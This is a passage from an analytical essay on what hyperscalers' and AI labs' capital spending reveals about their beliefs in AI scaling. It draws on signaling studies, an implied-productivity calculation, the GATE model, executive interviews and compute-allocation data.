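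Investors may also correctly see a larger budget as good news but overestimate how good it is. The budget can mean that a company has better opportunities, which justifies a higher share price on the day it is announced. If managers then spend more than those opportunities warrant, and investors have not allowed for it, the price drifts down as results come in. Companies that invested heavily lagged their benchmarks by about 1.3 percentage points a year. If both findings applied to the same company, that lag would erase a one-point gain from the announcement in less than a year.

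This sequence requires investors to make a systematic mistake. In the worked example above, they avoid it because they know that strong companies overinvest and set the price accordingly. Signaling alone can therefore explain excessive spending but not the poor returns that followed. If Titman and colleagues are right, even professional investors have tended to read too much into heavy investment.

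### Optimistic talk, and cuts that signal strength

The San Francisco Fed's *Is Optimism for Artificial Intelligence Boosting Investment?* (2026) offers the most direct comparison of what companies say about AI with what they spend. Aakash Kalyani and Huiyu Li searched American companies' quarterly earnings calls for sentences about AI. They scored each call by subtracting the number of negative words in those sentences from the number of positive ones, then dividing by the number of sentences in the whole call. They classed a company as AI-positive if its score was well above the average since 2012. By the third quarter of 2025, almost a quarter of public companies qualified.

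In the first three quarters of 2025, investment by AI-positive companies grew about 25 percentage points faster than investment by other companies. But the very largest companies contributed 10 of the 11 points of growth in the AI-positive group's physical investment, and most of that came from Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta. Many other AI-positive companies barely raised their investment. Apple was also AI-positive but did not join the other giants' building boom.

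The comparison shows that optimistic talk is a poor predictor of which companies will build data centers, since smaller companies can rent computing power from the largest ones. But it cannot show that private optimism caused the largest companies' spending. Earnings calls are public, and a company that has just spent $100 billion on data centers has good reason to sound positive about AI.

Companies sometimes show confidence by cutting investment. *The Signaling Role of Seemingly Myopic Investment Behavior* (Aghamolla, Fang and Fu, 2022, revised June 2026) considers a company whose share price has fallen for reasons its managers know are temporary. By cutting research and development (R&D), the managers can raise reported profit and show that the business is healthy. A company in lasting trouble finds this harder to copy.

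One test of the idea used a 2003 scandal, in which investors pulled money out of mutual funds under investigation for illegal trading. The funds then had to sell shares in companies that had done nothing wrong. Companies more exposed to those funds were more likely to cut R&D and so meet or just beat analysts' profit forecasts. A one-standard-deviation rise in exposure made this 16.4 percentage points more likely, compared with an average frequency of 11.2%. Highly exposed companies that made these cuts and met or just beat forecasts had better share returns over the next three years than similar companies.

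In the model, the strongest companies don't need to cut R&D, because their profits already show their strength. Economists call this counter-signaling. So neither heavy spending nor restraint has a fixed meaning. But the result doesn't fully apply to data centers. Companies deduct most R&D from profit immediately but spread the cost of a data center over years, so canceling one does little for this quarter's profit.

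### From hundreds of companies to four

The contrast between industrial companies and utilities is probably useful for interpreting AI spending. Investors learned something from an industrial company's budget because the return on new investment was uncertain, but they learned little from a utility's because regulators had fixed the return. By the same logic, outsiders learn little from a decision to build a data center that has a guaranteed customer.

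Titman and colleagues found that companies that invested heavily did worse than others when their managers were safe from hostile bidders, and that the gap was wider among companies with plenty of cash. Both conditions apply to giants such as Amazon and Alphabet, which have plenty of cash and which hardly anyone could afford to buy. This makes it more plausible that some of their spending exceeds what their opportunities justify, whatever their managers know about AI.

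The size of the effects does not carry over to AI spending. McConnell and Muscarella's typical budget changes were between 9% and 36% of the previous budget, while the Financial Times' totals for four hyperscalers imply a 77% rise in 2026. Many AI announcements also cover single sites or plans for several years ahead, which McConnell and Muscarella excluded.

Averages over hundreds of companies also can't establish what one company's managers believe. Among industrial companies that raised their budgets, 38% of the two-day returns were zero or negative. Companies that invested less outperformed those that invested more in only about two-thirds of the years that Titman and colleagues studied. Four companies over three or four years provide far less evidence than 285 companies in many industries, especially if the four copy one another.

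The studies also measured changes in how investors valued a company, which could have causes other than managers' beliefs about a technology.

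## Working back from the amount spent to the belief behind it

Wachter and Wachter ask what managers would have to believe for a company's budget to make sense, whereas studies of share prices show how investors judged that budget. They assume that companies keep investing until they expect the last dollar to earn only its required return. If such a company suddenly wants far more equipment, its managers must think equipment has become more productive, and the amount they buy indicates how much more productive they think it is.

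### From investment to productivity

The calculation starts with a formula for the AI sector's output, z^(2/3) × K^(1/3). K is capital, meaning the stock of data centers and equipment, and z is productivity, which covers everything else that affects output. Each extra unit of capital adds less output than the one before. A company therefore stops buying when the next unit would add just enough each year to cover r, the required return, and d, the share of capital that wears out or becomes obsolete in a year:

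(1/3) × (z/K)^(2/3) = r + d

If r and d stay the same, z/K must too, so a company that thinks its productivity has tripled wants three times as much capital. Wachter and Wachter therefore don't need to know the required return, as long as it hasn't changed.

They set d at 0.25, for equipment that lasts about four years. They treat 2022 as a normal year, in which the five hyperscalers' $155 billion of capex only replaced worn-out capital. That puts the initial capital at 155/0.25, or $620 billion. Then they suppose that productivity rose by some multiple m shortly before 2024. In the first year, the companies replace a quarter of their old capital and buy enough to bring the total to m times its old level. In each of the next three years, they replace a quarter of the larger stock. Over the four years, they invest d + (m − 1) + 3dm times their initial capital. Solving for m gives:

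productivity multiple = (cumulative investment / initial capital + 1 − d) / (1 + 3d)

Wachter and Wachter's figures for 2024 to 2027 total $2,452 billion, so the multiple is (2,452/620 + 0.75)/1.75, or about 2.7. If productivity had risen by less than that, the companies would be losing money on part of what they buy.

This is a belief about a rise that has already happened. The companies in this part of the model don't expect another breakthrough, so they don't have to believe in AGI to believe the 2.7 figure. Because the AI sector was only about 3% of the economy before the boom, a single rise of this size adds about 5% to GDP by 2030. That is still far more than the productivity gain of about 0.7% over ten years that the economist Daron Acemoglu, whom Wachter and Wachter cite, expects from AI.

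Their more dramatic scenarios add a 50% chance of another 2.7-fold rise in 2029 and the same chance in 2030. One further rise would bring the GDP gain to about 20%, and two would bring it to 58%, which they call the singularity scenario. They chose 50% because it represents the greatest uncertainty and did not infer it from capex, so the 58% is an assumption rather than the hyperscalers' revealed forecast.

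### How firm is the 2.7?

The estimate for 2027 makes up 44% of the $2,452 billion, and no company had issued formal guidance for that year. Wachter and Wachter based this estimate on signed leases, customer contracts and recent growth. For example, they cite Microsoft's leases that had not yet started, mostly for data centers, which grew from $92.7 billion in June 2025 to $196.6 billion in March 2026. The table uses their formula for other totals, with an adjustment where there are fewer years of replacement.

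| Investment counted | Total ($ billion) | Multiple |
|---|---|---|
| 2024–2025, already spent | 607 | 1.4 |
| 2024–2026, using the 2026 forecast | 1,362 | 2.0 |
| 2024–2027, with 2027 the same as 2026 | 2,117 | 2.4 |
| 2024–2027, using the 2027 estimate | 2,452 | 2.7 |

The upper rows probably understate the belief, since the companies were still building. But by this method, money spent by the end of 2025 implies a rise of only 40%, and the rest of the implied rise comes from plans and estimates. Those plans have since grown to about $820 billion for 2026, and if spending were the same in 2027, the multiple would be 2.5.

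The result also depends on the starting point. Alphabet expects to use its servers for six years, and if all the capital lasted that long, the multiple would drop to 2.3. On the other hand, Wachter and Wachter point out that the $155 billion spent in 2022 included warehouses and offices. If half of that spending was unrelated to AI and stayed constant, the multiple would be 4.4. They also leave out ordinary growth. A cloud business that grew by 20% a year without any new technology would need about twice as much capital after four years, and their method would count that increase as part of the AI boom.

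If companies had reacted to a single jump in productivity, they would have invested about $1.2 trillion in 2024 and $420 billion in each later year. Actual spending started at $226 billion and kept accelerating. Wachter and Wachter say that they aim for orders of magnitude and do not try to match the yearly pattern. Waiting times for chips and electricity could explain some of the delay. Or managers may have become more optimistic every year, in which case there is no single belief to infer.

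### Which beliefs fit the same spending

The 2.7 describes managers who are certain. If they instead see a probability p that productivity will rise by a multiple M, and otherwise expect no change, the model's rule for investing under uncertainty gives:

capital wanted / initial capital = [(1 − p) + p × M^(2/3)]^(3/2)

Three managers with different beliefs all want 2.7 times the capital: one is sure of a 2.7-fold rise, one sees a 50% chance of a 4.9-fold rise, and one sees a 10% chance of a 33-fold rise. The third thinks AI will probably disappoint. Total spending therefore reflects both how likely managers think success is and how big they think it would be, and an outsider can't separate the two without other evidence. In the model, companies can get their money back on equipment they turn out not to need. If they can't, an unlikely rise has to be larger or more probable to justify the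 same purchase.

Expecting productivity to rise is also different from believing in scaling. In this model, productivity (z) rises whenever the same equipment becomes more valuable to its owner. Better AI models could cause that, but so could new customers for existing models, more effective advertising or software that serves more users per chip. A manager could therefore expect a 2.7-fold rise in z while believing that larger training runs no longer yield worthwhile improvements. Another manager could expect scaling to keep improving AI models without raising z, because competition would pass all the benefit to customers.

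Wachter and Wachter acknowledge two other possible explanations for the spending. Managers may share a mistaken belief about productivity, in which case their investment would reflect that belief rather than their companies' actual productivity. Or the companies may be in a winner-take-all race, in which each invests as if it will capture a larger share of the market than they could all have at once. To test how much such a race would matter, they repeated the calculation for each company as if it expected to be the only survivor.

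| Company | Capex in 2022 ($ billion) | Capex in 2024–2027 ($ billion) | Multiple |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 64 | 700 | 2.0 |
| Meta | 31 | 441 | 2.5 |
| Alphabet | 31 | 579 | 3.1 |
| Microsoft | 24 | 534 | 3.6 |
| Oracle | 5 | 198 | 6.1 |

Each company would still need productivity to at least double. But this doesn't rule out the race as an explanation, because a company that expects to take its rivals' customers would also want more equipment, even if AI were no more useful overall. The ranking is also weak evidence of how confident each company is. Oracle has the highest multiple because it had so little capital in 2022, while Amazon's starting figure includes its delivery network.

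Market power would bias the estimate the other way. A company that can raise its prices by keeping capacity scarce builds less than the simple rule implies, so a given amount of investment would reflect a bigger rise in productivity. Cautious managers who prefer a quiet life would have the same effect. Wachter and Wachter make the whole estimate conditional on the companies not destroying value in aggregate. That is a strong assumption, given how badly heavy investors did in Titman and colleagues' study.

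### What the equipment has to earn

The same assumptions imply how much profit the companies need. If $620 billion of capital grows 2.7-fold, it reaches about $1.67 trillion. Wachter and Wachter use a required return of 15%, so with depreciation of 25% the equipment has to earn 40% of its value each year, which economists call the user cost of capital. That is about $670 billion a year in gross profit, meaning revenue minus running costs such as electricity, before subtracting depreciation.

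By the same rule, the equipment that the four largest hyperscalers owned before the boom had to earn about $250 billion a year, and no one thought that required AGI. The boom added about $420 billion a year. The popular argument that only AGI could bring in so much is about the two amounts together. Their sum is close to the cash from all the companies' operations, which was running at about $660 billion a year in the first nine months of 2026.

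The benefit AI would have to provide to customers depends on how much of it sellers keep. Suppose all $670 billion came from savings on labor. If sellers kept a third, AI would have to save $2 trillion a year, or 4% of worldwide pay, which Epoch AI puts at roughly $50 trillion. If cheap rival models cut the sellers' share to a tenth, the savings would have to be $6.7 trillion, or 13%. Even 4% would be extraordinary for one technology within a few years, but it does not require AGI, and advertising or new products could supply part of the money.

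### Too little for someone who is certain

Some people draw the opposite conclusion from the same spending, arguing that insiders should be investing far more if they were sure AI would soon do nearly all paid work. By the rule above, companies certain of earning a tenth of worldwide pay, $5 trillion a year, could justify $12.5 trillion of equipment, more than seven times the $1.67 trillion.

Epoch AI's model *GATE* (2025) takes this reasoning much further. It links investment to "effective compute", which combines the amount of hardware and the efficiency of algorithms. As effective compute grows, AI can take over a larger share of work tasks and do more of each. That raises output, and some of the extra output can be reinvested in AI. The model includes the cost of expanding too quickly. An imaginary planner with perfect foresight divides output between consumption and investment to maximize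 people's consumption over time.

Under these assumptions, the model's best level of AI investment for 2025 was $25 trillion, Epoch AI later reported. That is about 66 times the $381 billion that Wachter and Wachter count for the five hyperscalers that year, and 50 times the $500 billion announced for OpenAI's Stargate project. The figure is so high mainly because full automation would let AI capture much of what the world now pays for labor. Epoch AI treats the gap as a sign that the world may be investing far too little.

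The gap is weak evidence that hyperscalers privately doubt automation, because GATE's planner differs from a company in ways that all lead it to spend more. The planner counts every benefit to society, while a company counts only what it can charge for. The planner is assumed to know how much compute automation will take, and it does not depend on lenders. Epoch AI built an optional version in which investors are unsure how compute translates into automation, and expects this uncertainty to moderate investment. The model also leaves out limits on training data and treats work as a simple list of tasks to automate. At most, the comparison rules out insiders who are certain of near-term automation, certain they will profit from it, and able to borrow without limit.

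### Why a believer might not buy more

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, expects a "country of geniuses in a data center". Wachter and Wachter interpret this as 300 million additional workers each producing $175,000 a year, or about $52 trillion in total. That is about 22 times what the AI sector in their model produces after the first boom, and reaching it would take roughly three more booms of the same size. By their measure, investment through 2027 is far below what this forecast would justify if it were certain.

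In February 2026, Dwarkesh Patel asked Amodei on the Dwarkesh Podcast why Anthropic was not buying as much compute as it could get if he really expected such systems within a few years. Amodei said he was at least 95% sure they would arrive within ten years and had a hunch, about 50/50, that it would take only one to three. He was less sure how soon revenue would follow. Once the systems arrived, it might take another year or two, or conceivably five, for revenue to reach trillions of dollars.

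A buyer has to commit to compute before knowing what its revenue will be, because reserving or building a data center takes a year or two. Amodei said Anthropic's revenue had been growing tenfold each year and stood at about $10 billion a year at the start of 2026. Another two years of that growth would bring it to $1 trillion a year by the end of 2027. Anthropic could order compute to match, at $1 trillion a year for five years, but it would owe that amount whatever its revenue turned out to be. If revenue reached only $800 billion, he said, nothing could save the company. Revenue would be $250 billion if growth were fivefold instead of tenfold, and $100 billion if the last tenfold increase came a year late.

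Amodei also expected less gain from the extra compute than Patel did, because returns to scaling diminish. Patel replied that the extra compute would matter if a competitor had it. Amodei conceded that it would bring some gain, but said the competitor might go bankrupt first. He added that nobody could manufacture $10 trillion worth of compute by mid-2027 anyway.

A bet of this size could ruin the buyer, so a lab can be confident about the technology and still buy cautiously. Its purchases therefore indicate only the minimum confidence it must have. Patel remarked that Amodei's caution would suit someone who thought trillions in revenue were ten years away. Amodei rejected that view and said he found it hard to imagine such revenue not arriving before 2030, but Patel could not have inferred which timeline he believed from his purchases alone.

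Amodei thought the industry's total spending did match his forecast. He estimated that companies were building 10 to 15 gigawatts of capacity in 2026 and that this amount would roughly triple every year, to about 300 gigawatts in 2029. At $10–15 billion a year per gigawatt, that would cost $3–4.5 trillion a year. Like much of Wachter and Wachter's estimate, this defense relies on spending that hasn't happened yet.

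Amodei also gave a reason to distrust any calculation that infers a company's beliefs from its spending. He had the impression that some other companies had "not written down the spreadsheet" and were making deals because they sounded cool. He had an obvious interest in making competitors look reckless. But if he was right about even one of them, we can't infer from its spending that it held the belief needed to justify that spending, because no one there had worked out what that belief was.

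### Optimism that leaves something behind

In Wachter and Wachter's calculation, either productivity has risen as much as managers think, or the managers have made a mistake and wasted money. *Speculative Growth and the AI "Bubble"* (Caballero, 2026) describes a third possibility, in which investors are too optimistic about a technology that works, and their optimism permanently changes the economy.

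In his model, AI equipment does tasks that workers used to do, so more income goes to the owners of capital. As these owners get richer, they want to save more and will accept lower returns. The economy can therefore settle at a low level of AI capital, where investors demand high returns, or at a high level, where they accept low ones. Once the economy passes a threshold between the two, it can keep growing toward the high level even if investors aren't overoptimistic. But if it starts below the threshold, investors who price assets correctly will never pay enough to get it across.

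Mistaken investors can get it across. Suppose they believe AI capital will earn an extra return of x a year, when the true extra return is zero. They pay more for existing equipment, which makes it profitable to build more. As results fail to confirm the belief, it fades:

x after t years = initial x / (1 + ht)

Here h measures how quickly investors learn at the start. If they begin by expecting an extra 6% a year and h is 0.5, they expect 3% after two years, 2% after four and 1% after ten. The outcome depends on whether the economy crosses the threshold before the belief becomes too weak to support the investment. If it does, prices come down but the equipment remains worth maintaining and adding to. If investors learn too quickly, prices crash and the capital stock gradually shrinks back to its old level.

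In the model, investors consume less while they finance the transition and earn less than they expected, whether or not it succeeds. Workers' wages never fall below their starting level and end up higher if the transition succeeds, although workers receive a smaller share of total income.

This makes it harder to tell whether insiders are right. In the successful case, the investors misjudged their returns, but an outsider looking back might conclude otherwise because the data centers survived and the technology transformed production. In the failed case, a crash would not show that the technology was useless. The model also gives reason to doubt one of Wachter and Wachter's long-run estimates, a 4% chance each year after 2030 of another productivity boom. They derive it from the price of American shares relative to dividends, so if those prices reflect a passing optimism, the estimate is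 too high.

Caballero did not fit his model to data, and his numerical examples are only illustrations, so the model doesn't show which side of the threshold the AI boom is on. All the investors in the model hold the same belief and learn from the same evidence. None of them has inside information, but they still build so much that an outsider could easily think they do.

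## What the spending is a bet on: better models, more users or market share

A company might order 100,000 AI chips because it expects larger training runs to produce better models. It might instead expect more people to use existing models, plan to rent out the chips, or hope to improve an existing business such as search or advertising. Only the first of these bets depends directly on scaling, but all four lead to the same order, so a calculation like Wachter and Wachter's can't be used to tell them apart.

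### How each bet could fail

A company that pays for larger training runs loses its bet if those runs stop producing worthwhile gains. It can also lose if scaling works but rivals copy the results. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, warned in a November 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel that a lab could do all the hard work and still be "one copy away" from seeing its model become a commodity. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) cites Anthropic's claim that MiniMax, a Chinese developer, extracted more than 13 million exchanges from its Claude models.

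A bet on inference fails if usage stops growing, or if engineers cut the compute needed per answer faster than usage grows. It would suffer only partly if models stopped improving, because existing users would have no reason to leave, but new uses might arrive more slowly. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) describes explosive growth in demand in early 2026, particularly for coding and agents (AI systems that carry out tasks over many steps), both of which had depended on recent improvements in models.

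Renting out capacity is profitable unless tenants run out of money or build their own data centers, or so many companies build them that rents fall. A plateau is dangerous mainly when the tenants are labs that need the chips for research. The risk is greatest for neoclouds, the smaller rental specialists such as CoreWeave. IT-Online's *Despite record AI growth, neoclouds' finances are under pressure* (2026) quotes an analyst who warns that their order books are not cash, because they must first spend tens of billions of dollars, mostly borrowed, to deliver what they have sold.

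A company can also start with one bet and end up with another. xAI used its Colossus 1 data center in Memphis for its own models, but in 2026 it agreed to rent the whole site, along with part of Colossus 2, to Anthropic for up to $15 billion a year, according to Epoch AI. A competitor's models now run there, though an outsider could have taken the construction of Colossus as a sign of xAI's faith in its own next model.

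AI spending meant to help an existing business fails if it brings in no extra revenue, or if AI answers people's questions without showing them the ads that fund search. A plateau in frontier models might even help Google, since rival chatbots would stop getting better at replacing its search engine. A plateau also wouldn't stop Meta from improving the systems that choose what Instagram users see. These systems are large transformers, the type of neural network chatbots use, but Meta can judge them by how long people keep scrolling.

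A hyperscaler can buy chips without committing to one bet. *Capital Efficiency, Isolation, Risk, and Ruin in Generative AI Inference Serving Infrastructure* (St. Amant, Parayil and colleagues, 2026) describes how developing models, serving them and renting out chips by the hour compete for the same scarce hardware. The researchers work at Microsoft, which does all three. If one use disappoints, the company can move chips to another. This lowers the belief threshold for scaling, just as having ordinary cloud customers did in the earlier worked example.

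### How a plateau could increase inference

Spending could rise after scaling stalls if usage responds strongly enough to price. In a hypothetical example, a lab uses 100 units of compute, 60 for research and training and 40 for serving customers. When scaling stalls, it halves its research and training to 30 units. Because it no longer replaces its models every few months, its engineers have time to halve the compute each task needs. If lower prices then triple the number of tasks, serving takes 60 units and the lab needs 90 in total. If the number of tasks quadruples, serving takes 80 units and the lab needs 110, more than the original 100.

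Engineers do find savings of this size. St. Amant and colleagues grouped requests to a model by length, so short ones no longer waited behind long ones. In one peak hour of real traffic, this roughly halved the number of chips needed. Companies could also design chips around a model they expected to keep for years, and businesses might be more willing to build software on a model that isn't about to change.

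There is some evidence from Bedrock, Amazon's service for running AI models from many developers, that usage is growing faster than prices are falling. *现金流“烧穿了”！亚马逊电话会* (鲍, 2026) reports that the number of tokens (the fragments of text that models read and write) Bedrock processed grew nearly 17-fold in a year, while Fortune 500 companies' spending on it grew nearly sevenfold. The two figures cover different groups of customers, so they don't give an exact change in price. More importantly, the models improved a lot that year, and nobody knows how much of the growth would have happened without that improvement. New models have also lowered prices. Anthropic says its Opus 5.5 costs about 40% less per task than Opus 5. If progress plateaued and such savings ended, the case for more inference would be weaker.

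### How labs divide their compute

The best figures on how labs use compute come from OpenAI and Anthropic. In the table, R&D covers both research and training.

| Lab and period | R&D | Serving customers |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | about three-quarters | about a quarter |
| OpenAI, 2025 | roughly half | roughly half |
| Anthropic, first half of 2025 | at least 51% | at most 44%, excluding free use |
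| Anthropic, first half of 2026 | at least 66% | at most 27%, excluding free use |

Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent $5 billion on R&D compute and $1.8 billion on inference in 2024. The estimate relies on documents that OpenAI showed investors in September 2024, so the figures for the last three months of the year are projections. It excludes what Microsoft spent running OpenAI's models in its own products. The rough half-and-half split for 2025 comes from Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026).

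The most recent figures are Anthropic's, which come partly from the filing for its planned stock market listing and partly from estimates in Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026). Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, up from $2.33 billion a year earlier. About 71% of the increase went to R&D, which here includes Anthropic's own use of Claude. The two labs' R&D shares therefore moved in opposite directions, so there is no single trend for the industry.

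Even within R&D, the training run that produces a finished model takes a small share of compute spending. Denain and Wu put that share at 9.6% for OpenAI in 2024, 22.6% for MiniMax and 12.3% for Z.ai, another Chinese developer. The rest goes to running experiments, generating training data, and training models that the companies never release.

Final training runs probably use only a small share of the world's AI compute. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the frontier labs inside Google and Meta together used less than half of that compute at the end of 2025. Even if all five devoted two-thirds of their compute to R&D, as Anthropic does, their R&D would use at most a third of the world total. Applied to that third, Denain and Wu's percentages put final training runs at between 3% and 8% of the total. The calculation is rough because it combines different years and treats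 spending as equivalent to computing power, but it suggests that giant training runs alone could not justify the hyperscalers' combined budgets.

### Why the line between training and inference has blurred

Reinforcement learning uses a lot of inference to train a model. The model makes many attempts at a task, such as fixing a faulty program, and a test scores each one. Training then makes the model more likely to produce the kind of attempt that scored well. The lab runs the model to generate these attempts, just as it does to serve customers, but counts the cost as R&D.

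Reasoning models also make it harder to separate spending on better models from spending on serving users. They work through a problem in many intermediate steps before answering, and they often do better with more steps. If a lab lets a model write ten times as much before it answers, one question takes roughly ten times the compute or more. This is a form of scaling, but when a customer asks the question, the lab counts the cost as inference.

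An insider who believes in scaling might buy chips for inference. Token use can grow rapidly without rapid growth in users, because the same people may be asking harder questions or leaving agents to work for hours.

### Cloud growth, and the labs behind it

Recent cloud results support the view that hyperscalers are building for customers. In the third quarter of 2026, revenue grew by 103% at Google Cloud, 48% at Microsoft's Azure and 39% at AWS. Financial Express' *Amazon Q3 operating income jumps 61% to $28.1 billion* (2026) reports that AWS's operating income rose 56% from a year earlier, to $17.8 billion. That figure does not yet reflect most of the depreciation on AWS's newest equipment.

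Shortages are further evidence of demand. The price of renting a chip for an hour rose by about 30% between the start of 2026 and late May, according to Epoch AI. If hyperscalers had built mainly in the hope of a future breakthrough, rents should be falling and many chips should be idle. Amazon's Andy Jassy said in October that customers were taking new capacity almost as soon as Amazon installed it. Alphabet has so little spare capacity that it is using other companies' clouds, and The Business Times' *Alphabet shares fall after revenue miss, cash burn worsens* (2026) reports that the company expects this to reduce its profit margins in the near term.

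But a shortage today doesn't guarantee demand when the next data centers open. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI and Anthropic are the most likely causes of the shortage, and much of the computing power they rent is for research. So a cloud company can be betting on demand from customers who are themselves betting on better models.

Contracted backlog, the value of signed but undelivered orders, shows the same dependence. AWS's backlog stood at $578 billion, more than three years of revenue at its current rate. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic grows more reliant on Google, Amazon, Microsoft* (2026) reports that Anthropic has committed to spend at least $110 billion with Amazon by 2036. If the backlog includes all of that, Anthropic accounts for about 19% of it, and OpenAI's contract for Trainium capacity adds to the labs' share. Anthropic has also committed at least $114.5 billion to Google and $44.9 billion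 to Microsoft. Its minimum commitments to the three companies total almost six times its annualized revenue for the second quarter of 2026.

If two-thirds of Anthropic's spending with Amazon went to R&D, about $73 billion of AWS's backlog would depend on Anthropic's belief that research will continue to be worth its cost. The rest would depend on users, and Anthropic has many for now. Amazon, Google and Microsoft sell Claude to their own cloud customers, and these sales brought in 48% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026.

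Smaller cloud companies often depend more on one buyer. Sean (2026), in *Customer Concentration, Explained*, finds that the largest customer provided 30% of CoreWeave's revenue in the September quarter and 33% of revenue at Nebius, another neocloud. Investors seem well aware of the risk. Cape Fear Advisors (2026), in *Adding It Up*, describe how CoreWeave's shares fell 8% and Oracle's fell 6% on October 8, when the Financial Times reported that OpenAI's annualized revenue was approaching $50 billion, not the $70 billion in earlier reports. The gap between the two revenue figures came from how people had counted sales through cloud partners.

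### What each company sells

The same plateau would affect the four largest spenders differently because they sell different things.

| Company | Main uses for its AI equipment | Likely effect of a plateau |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Renting out capacity, running many developers' models | Less demand from labs, perhaps more from other businesses |
| Microsoft | Renting out capacity, office and coding software | Similar, with cheaper models for its own software |
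| Alphabet | Search and advertising, cloud, its own Gemini models | Less demand from labs, but a weaker threat to search |
| Meta | Advertising and recommendations, its own Muse models | Little return on frontier research, little effect on recommendations |

Amazon needs customers to run models, but it doesn't need them to choose any particular one. Millward (2026), in *Amazon Q3 Earnings*, reports that Jassy expects six to eight models to be able to handle at least 95% of workloads within two or three years, with most customers using several. If he is right, Amazon could do well without any lab keeping a clear lead. Amazon also sells its own chips. Mint's *Amazon's cloud business grows 39%, but $42 billion in cash flows out* (2026) puts annualized revenue at more than $25 billion each for the chip business and the AI cloud business.

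A company can gain from AI while losing market share, as Microsoft has. Dylan Patel, founder of the research firm SemiAnalysis, estimated in the Nadella interview that Microsoft's share of the AI coding assistant market had fallen from nearly all of it to under a quarter in a year. Over the same period, revenue from Microsoft's assistant, GitHub Copilot, roughly doubled to about $1 billion a year because the market had grown about tenfold. Nadella said he would accept a smaller share of a much larger market. Keeping rivals out is a different motive for spending, and it can justify building even when the market isn't growing.

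Alphabet is making all four bets. In the third quarter, advertising brought in $82 billion of its $127.6 billion revenue and cloud $30.7 billion. But Chittum reports that growth in search revenue slowed from 19% in the first quarter to 12% in the third. Some of Alphabet's AI spending may therefore be an attempt to protect its largest business. Google has said that about half of its computing power for machine learning goes to its cloud division. The other half supports both Google DeepMind, its frontier lab, and internal uses such as recommendations.

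Meta's spending is the closest to a direct bet on better models, because Meta has few outside customers who could use the chips its researchers don't need. But Epoch AI cites outside estimates from mid-2025 that Meta used only about half of its AI compute for frontier models and the other half for recommendations. Meta has since shifted compute toward frontier models, but it could move that compute back to recommendations.

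### Nadella's case for interchangeable capacity

In the second half of 2024, Microsoft gave up some data center sites it had planned to lease. Dylan Patel had expected Microsoft to have 12 to 13 gigawatts of capacity by 2028 and later lowered his forecast to about 9.5. Asked why, Nadella said Microsoft wanted a fleet that could switch between training, generating data and inference. He also didn't want Microsoft to become the host for a single lab, which would eventually build its own data centers.

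Nadella's main worry was getting stuck with the wrong equipment. A company that designs its network around one type of model could find much of it useless after a single technical breakthrough. Each new generation of chips also needs different power and cooling, so he preferred to spread construction over several years and avoid "four or five years of depreciation on one generation." Location matters too, because a huge site in Texas may be excellent for training but of little use to European customers whose data has to stay in Europe.

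Nadella said he was optimistic that scaling would continue. He wanted Microsoft to treat research compute as an R&D expense that had to grow, perhaps tenfold every 16 months or two years, while "the rest is all demand driven." Microsoft could build ahead of demand, but only with a credible forecast of who would use the capacity. Although he believed in scaling, he tried to build data centers that would not depend on it, so an outsider could not have worked out his view from most of what Microsoft built.

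Chips can't always be moved from one use to another. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* points out that labs may not control the chips that cloud companies use to sell access to the labs' models, in which case the labs can't move those chips to research. A hyperscaler may also have promised years of capacity to a tenant.

### Signs that point to scaling

Very large clusters at one site are better evidence of a bet on better models than total capex is. In a large training run, thousands of chips work on the same model and must constantly combine their results, so they need to be close together or have very fast connections. Answering a customer's question takes far fewer chips, so a company can serve its customers from many smaller sites. Microsoft's Fairwater 2, near Atlanta, has about five million network connections. Scott Guthrie, who runs Microsoft's cloud and AI business, said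 it offered about ten times the training capacity used for GPT-5 and that Microsoft had tried to achieve such an increase every 18 to 24 months. That is roughly three to five times a year, a schedule that makes most sense if the company expects larger training runs to be worthwhile.

Fast links between sites are an even more specific sign of a bet on scaling. Microsoft is connecting Fairwater 2 to a nearby data center and others in Wisconsin so that one training job can use all of them. When Dwarkesh Patel asked whether this was a big bet on scaling, Nadella confirmed the purpose but said the sites would also generate data and run models for customers. The bet on scaling is therefore mainly the extra cost of the links. Suppose the links add 10 to the cost of a site that costs 100, are worthless if scaling plateaus, and bring a net gain of 40 if it continues. The belief threshold for the links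 is then 10/50, or 20%, even though the company has spent 110 in total.

How long a company expects its equipment to last is a weaker sign of which bet it is making. A company that expects frontier models to keep needing newer chips might write off its old ones quickly, whereas if models plateaued, the old chips could run them for years. But better chips can make old ones obsolete even if models stop improving, and a company can move old chips from training to inference. Buildings that last for decades can serve any of the four bets.

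The share of compute that a lab keeps for research probably reveals more, especially when customers want that compute. Anthropic says customer demand has consistently exceeded its available compute. In the first half of 2026, it spent $2.4 billion on compute to serve customers and earned $16.3 billion in revenue, or almost $7 for each dollar. Moving $1 billion of compute from research to customers might have added several billion dollars in revenue, though probably less than that average suggests. Anthropic still kept at least two-thirds of its compute for R&D and internal use, so it must have thought this work was worth more than the sales it gave up, or that it would lose customers without better models.

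Some forecasters expect labs to go further. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* projects that a leading company in 2027 will use 35% of its compute for research experiments, 20% for generating training data and 5–10% for running the AI systems that do the research. A lab that moved toward such a split while customers were waiting for compute would show considerable confidence in automated research.

A high research share still doesn't prove that a lab believes larger training runs will produce better models. If scaling stalled, a lab might run more experiments to find other ways to improve its models, and its research share would rise. Outsiders would learn more by comparing the size of a lab's largest planned run with that of its last one, but labs rarely disclose how they allocate their compute.

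## How binding the commitments are and who bears the loss

A company's spending reveals a belief only if backing out would cost it money. In the base example, the option to cancel cheaply cut the belief threshold from 37.5% to 13%. Hyperscalers' plans mix commitments that cost almost nothing to abandon with others that could bind them for decades.

### From announcements to installed chips

The table ranks commitments roughly by the cost of backing out.

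| Commitment | Example | Cost of backing out |
|---|---|---|
| Press announcement | Talk of expanding Meta's Hyperion campus beyond five gigawatts | Embarrassment |
| Letter of intent | Nvidia's 2025 plan to invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI | Usually little or nothing |
| Guidance | Microsoft's capex forecast for 2026 | No penalty |
| Option or cancellable order | Microsoft's option to expand at a Texas site | Nothing for an unused option, perhaps a deposit or fee for an order |
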